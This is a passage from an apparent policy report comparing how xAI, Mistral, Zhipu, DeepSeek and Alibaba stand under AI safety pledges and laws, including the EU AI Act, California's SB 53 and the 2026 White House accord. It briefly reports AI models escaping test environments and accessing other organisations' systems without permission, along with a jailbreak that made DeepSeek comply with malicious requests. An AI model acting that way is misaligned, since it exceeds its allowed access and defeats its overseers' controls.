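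xAI failed on current harms despite having a published framework, while Zhipu and Alibaba, which have none, each got a C-. Reviewers cited reports that people had used Grok to produce sexual images of children and to undress people in photographs. xAI's framework focuses on mass violence and loss of control, so even perfect compliance might not have prevented these uses.

Survey answers also affected what the Future of Life Institute recorded about the frameworks. In November 2025 its *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) listed xAI's framework as substantially implemented. By July 2026 the entry had changed to "in progress", but xAI had also, for the first time, not returned the institute's survey. Over the same period, the entry for Meta, which did return the survey, improved from unclear to substantially implemented. Neither change is good evidence that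 the company's conduct had changed.

Companies also earn credit in the index for signing itself. Joining the Seoul commitments is one of the ten indicators for information sharing, and companies without a framework got some credit in the frameworks area for signing a relevant pledge. Even so, among the companies that never signed the White House commitments, those that signed in Seoul did no better overall than those that didn't. xAI, Zhipu and Mistral average 0.62 out of 4.3, while Alibaba and DeepSeek average 0.67. The four companies that signed both sets of commitments average 2.07.

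## Later agreements and laws, 2024 to 2026

### The Chinese commitments of December 2024

Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign the Seoul commitments in May 2024. The organisers had also approached other Chinese companies before the summit, according to *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025).

Seven months later, seventeen Chinese companies signed a similar text in China. The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) lists Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Huawei and Baidu among the signatories. The English version gives DeepSeek's name as "DeepQuest", but Singer confirms that DeepSeek signed. Moonshot was not among the first signatories.

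The companies promised to put someone in charge of safety, red-team their models before release, protect data and infrastructure, tell the public what their models can and can't do, and carry out safety research. Much of this repeats the 2023 commitments, but the priorities differ. For large models, the Chinese text emphasises reliability in fields such as healthcare, finance and law, and it never mentions biological or chemical weapons. It also includes safety measures for open-source projects, which matters for DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu because they publish model weights.

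The Chinese text has no equivalent of the Seoul promise to halt development when risks are too high. Singer suggests that such red lines may have looked too restrictive while the Chinese government was trying to show that it welcomed AI.

The commitments don't bind companies that didn't sign, and they set no penalties for breaking them. But the alliance takes guidance from China's industry ministry. Singer notes that the alliance's earlier recommendations and pledge, from 2019 and 2020, helped shape binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. So a Chinese company may have more reason than an American one to take a voluntary pledge seriously.

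Commentators disagree about whether DeepSeek has since backed away. In July 2025 CAICT, the state research institute behind the alliance, presented an expanded text that added international cooperation and the prevention of frontier risks. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) described DeepSeek as "conspicuously absent" from this second round. In a comment on the article, a reader said that the new text was a plan for future work that companies had not yet signed, and that DeepSeek had just disclosed how it was carrying out the original commitments.

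The official announcement of CAICT's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) lists a university and research institutes, not companies, as the bodies that presented the text with CAICT. This fits the reader's account better, and it makes DeepSeek's absence weak evidence that the company had changed its mind.

### The EU's code of practice and the law behind it

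The European Union's AI Act applies to developers whether or not they sign anything. Since 2 August 2025, any company that places a new general-purpose model on the EU market has had to:

- keep technical documentation
- give information to businesses that build on the model
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the training data

The Act adds duties for developers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes a model has if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. These developers must notify the European Commission, test the models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

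The code of practice, published on 10 July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance with these rules. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter concerns only models with systemic risk. A developer that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must show by other means that it meets them.

Mistral signed all three chapters of the code, though shortly before it came out Mensch had joined other European business leaders in asking the EU to delay parts of the Act for two years.

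xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It said that other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation, and it called the copyright provisions an overreach. It still has to obey the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Meta, which had signed both the 2023 and the Seoul commitments, refused to sign any of the code. No Chinese developer is known to have signed.

Companies that sign the safety chapter must give their framework to the EU's AI Office, but they need to publish only a summary, and only if that would help assess or reduce systemic risks. Mistral could therefore comply with the code without publishing the framework it promised in Seoul.

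The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could fine developers of general-purpose models. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to bring those models into compliance.

DeepSeek shows how a capable model can escape the stricter duties. The company reported that it trained V3, the model on which it built R1, on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), with 37 billion parameters active at a time. A common rule of thumb allows six calculations per active parameter per token:

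6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

This is about a third of the EU's threshold, even though R1 was close to the frontier. The Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its number of users. Otherwise, an open-source model below the threshold is exempt from the first two general duties, and its developer must provide only a copyright policy and a summary of training data. The AI Act applies to developers whether or not they signed voluntary commitments, but its systemic-risk rules may not cover capable models trained with less compute.

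### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. The strictest rules are for those whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. These large developers must:

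- publish a safety framework and follow it
- publish a report on each new frontier model, with a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks
- report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury
- regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally

The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and publish basic information about their models, but they don't need a framework.

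xAI is almost certainly a large developer under this law. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that Grok 4 took about five times as many calculations as the threshold. xAI's own revenue from AI was modest in 2025, but it had merged that March with the social network X, which took in far more than $500 million a year. xAI also adapted its framework to SB 53 two days before the law took effect.

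SB 53 makes xAI's promises legally enforceable, which they were not under the Seoul commitments. When xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 in August 2025 despite the model's score on the dishonesty test, it risked little more than criticism. If xAI broke its own framework in the same way today, it could be fined.

However, a company can reduce this risk by promising less. xAI removed its numerical limits in June 2026, six months after SB 53 took effect, though there is no evidence that it did so to avoid liability. The law requires a framework to describe how the company defines its risk thresholds, but allows it to withhold some details for reasons such as protecting trade secrets. It is uncertain whether xAI's mention of unpublished "risk tiers" meets this requirement.

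xAI has not accepted all of California's AI laws. In December 2025 it sued to block a separate law, AB 2013, which requires developers to disclose information about their training data. That matches its choice in Europe, where it signed the chapter on safety and rejected those on transparency and copyright.

The other non-signatories are probably outside SB 53. Mistral and Zhipu had revenue well below $500 million in 2025. Alibaba's revenue is far above that, but it is not publicly known to have trained a model above the computing threshold. DeepSeek trained V3 with about a thirtieth of the threshold amount. Later models may have come closer, but developers don't always publish enough information for outsiders to tell.

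The Trump administration opposes state laws of this kind. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes a December 2025 order as protecting AI from an "inconsistent and costly compliance regime" created by the states. But an executive order can't repeal a state law. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that Congress had tried to override state AI rules and was still deadlocked at the end of September 2026.

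### Federal testing before release

In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that tests AI models under voluntary agreements, announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements let CAISI evaluate models before release, according to the newsletter Superintelligence. OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar agreements with CAISI's predecessor in August 2024.

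xAI's agreement to government testing went further in one respect than the 2023 commitments, which asked companies to arrange outside testing but did not require them to let the government do it. The agreements place no obligation on companies that haven't signed one, and neither Mistral nor any Chinese developer is known to have signed.

CAISI can test a model without the developer's permission once the model's weights are public. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models, which it had downloaded and run on its own servers. Using a common jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards, testers got DeepSeek's most secure model to comply with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models they tested. CAISI is part of the US government, which sees China as a rival in AI, but other researchers can repeat the tests because the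 weights are public.

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that created a voluntary review of frontier models for up to 30 days before their release. In its fact sheet on the order, the White House celebrated the end of Biden's "overreaching and harmful AI policies", but the review relies on developers' cooperation, as the 2023 commitments did.

The administration had not published the framework for the review, so outsiders could not judge what participating companies had agreed to. A coalition letter of 9 September urged Trump to release it and objected to a confidential process that gave the government priority access to models (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The order does not compel xAI or any other developer to take part in the review.

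### The White House accord of September 2026

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" in the title means AI in general and is Trump's preferred name for it, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. Musk signed for xAI, the only one of the six that had not signed the 2023 commitments.

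The accord followed a series of incidents in which AI models got out of their test environments. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed such cases. Anthropic had reported four in which its Claude models accessed other organisations' systems without permission.

The text fits on one page, with the signatures on another. It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing" at companies that train and deploy frontier models:

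1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should prevent models from hacking or accessing systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
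4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and share best practices. The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn the four steps into law.

The board committee and the auditor go beyond the 2023 commitments, which let companies decide who would check their work. An outside auditor could make a particular difference at xAI, whose December 2025 framework provided only for internal audits. But none of the four points requires a company to publish the results, whereas the companies that signed the 2023 commitments promised public reports on new models.

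The accord sets no penalties or deadlines. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Duball found no announced means of enforcement. Trump said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could deal with people who misuse AI, but he did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, the agency best placed to act when a company breaks a public promise.

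Trump also said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord and a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise", as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Five days later he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Carter (2026) in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. This may be the committee Trump had in mind, but naming its members doesn't give it any power over the companies.

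#### Who wrote it and who didn't sign

Much of the accord seems to have come from Meta, one of the companies it is meant to restrain. Stan (2026), in *Zuckerberg drafted Trump's AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign*, summarises reports by Semafor and Politico that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, came up with the idea while talking to House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. Zuckerberg then discussed it with Nvidia's Jensen Huang and circulated a draft before the White House lunch.

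The two reports relied on several unnamed sources, but the accounts agree. Two of Politico's sources said Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text. Meta declined to comment to Politico. Zuckerberg told reporters the accord was "a start" and something the whole industry could support.

Microsoft and Amazon did not sign it, although Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch. Both companies had been among the first seven signatories in 2023. Since Nadella and Bezos were in the room, their companies probably had a chance to sign. It is not certain that xAI had such a chance in 2023.

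It is unclear why neither company signed. Microsoft had agreed to government testing only four months earlier, so it evidently didn't object to all outside scrutiny. Both companies offer customers models from developers that did sign, but they also train their own.

No further signatories are known, and Hiscott and Hendrycks still counted six on 13 October, all of them American. There is no evidence that the White House asked Mistral or any Chinese developer to join.

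Critics objected more to the accord's weakness than to its short list of companies. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that he was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing". Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers could reduce the harm, which implies that two more signatures would have changed little.

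Even the signatories and the administration disagreed about how much the accord had settled. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Rugaber and colleagues pointed out that the companies were already doing, or had previously promised, some of what they had agreed to.

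### Five absentees compared

In the table, "no" means there is no public record that the developer signed. The AI Act applies only to models that a developer places on the EU market.

| Instrument | xAI | Mistral | Zhipu | DeepSeek | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 commitments | No | No | No | No | No |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Signed | Signed | Signed | No | No |
| Chinese commitments, December 2024 | No | No | Signed | Signed | Signed |
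| EU code of practice, 2025 | Safety and security chapter only | Signed in full | No | No | No |
| EU AI Act (binding) | Applies | Applies | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| California's SB 53 (binding) | Almost certainly applies | Probably exempt | Probably exempt | Probably exempt | Probably exempt |
| CAISI testing agreement | Signed, May 2026 | No | No | No | No |
| Voluntary federal review, June 2026 | Participation unknown | Participation unknown | Participation unknown | Participation unknown | Participation unknown |
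| 2026 accord | Signed | No | No | No | No |
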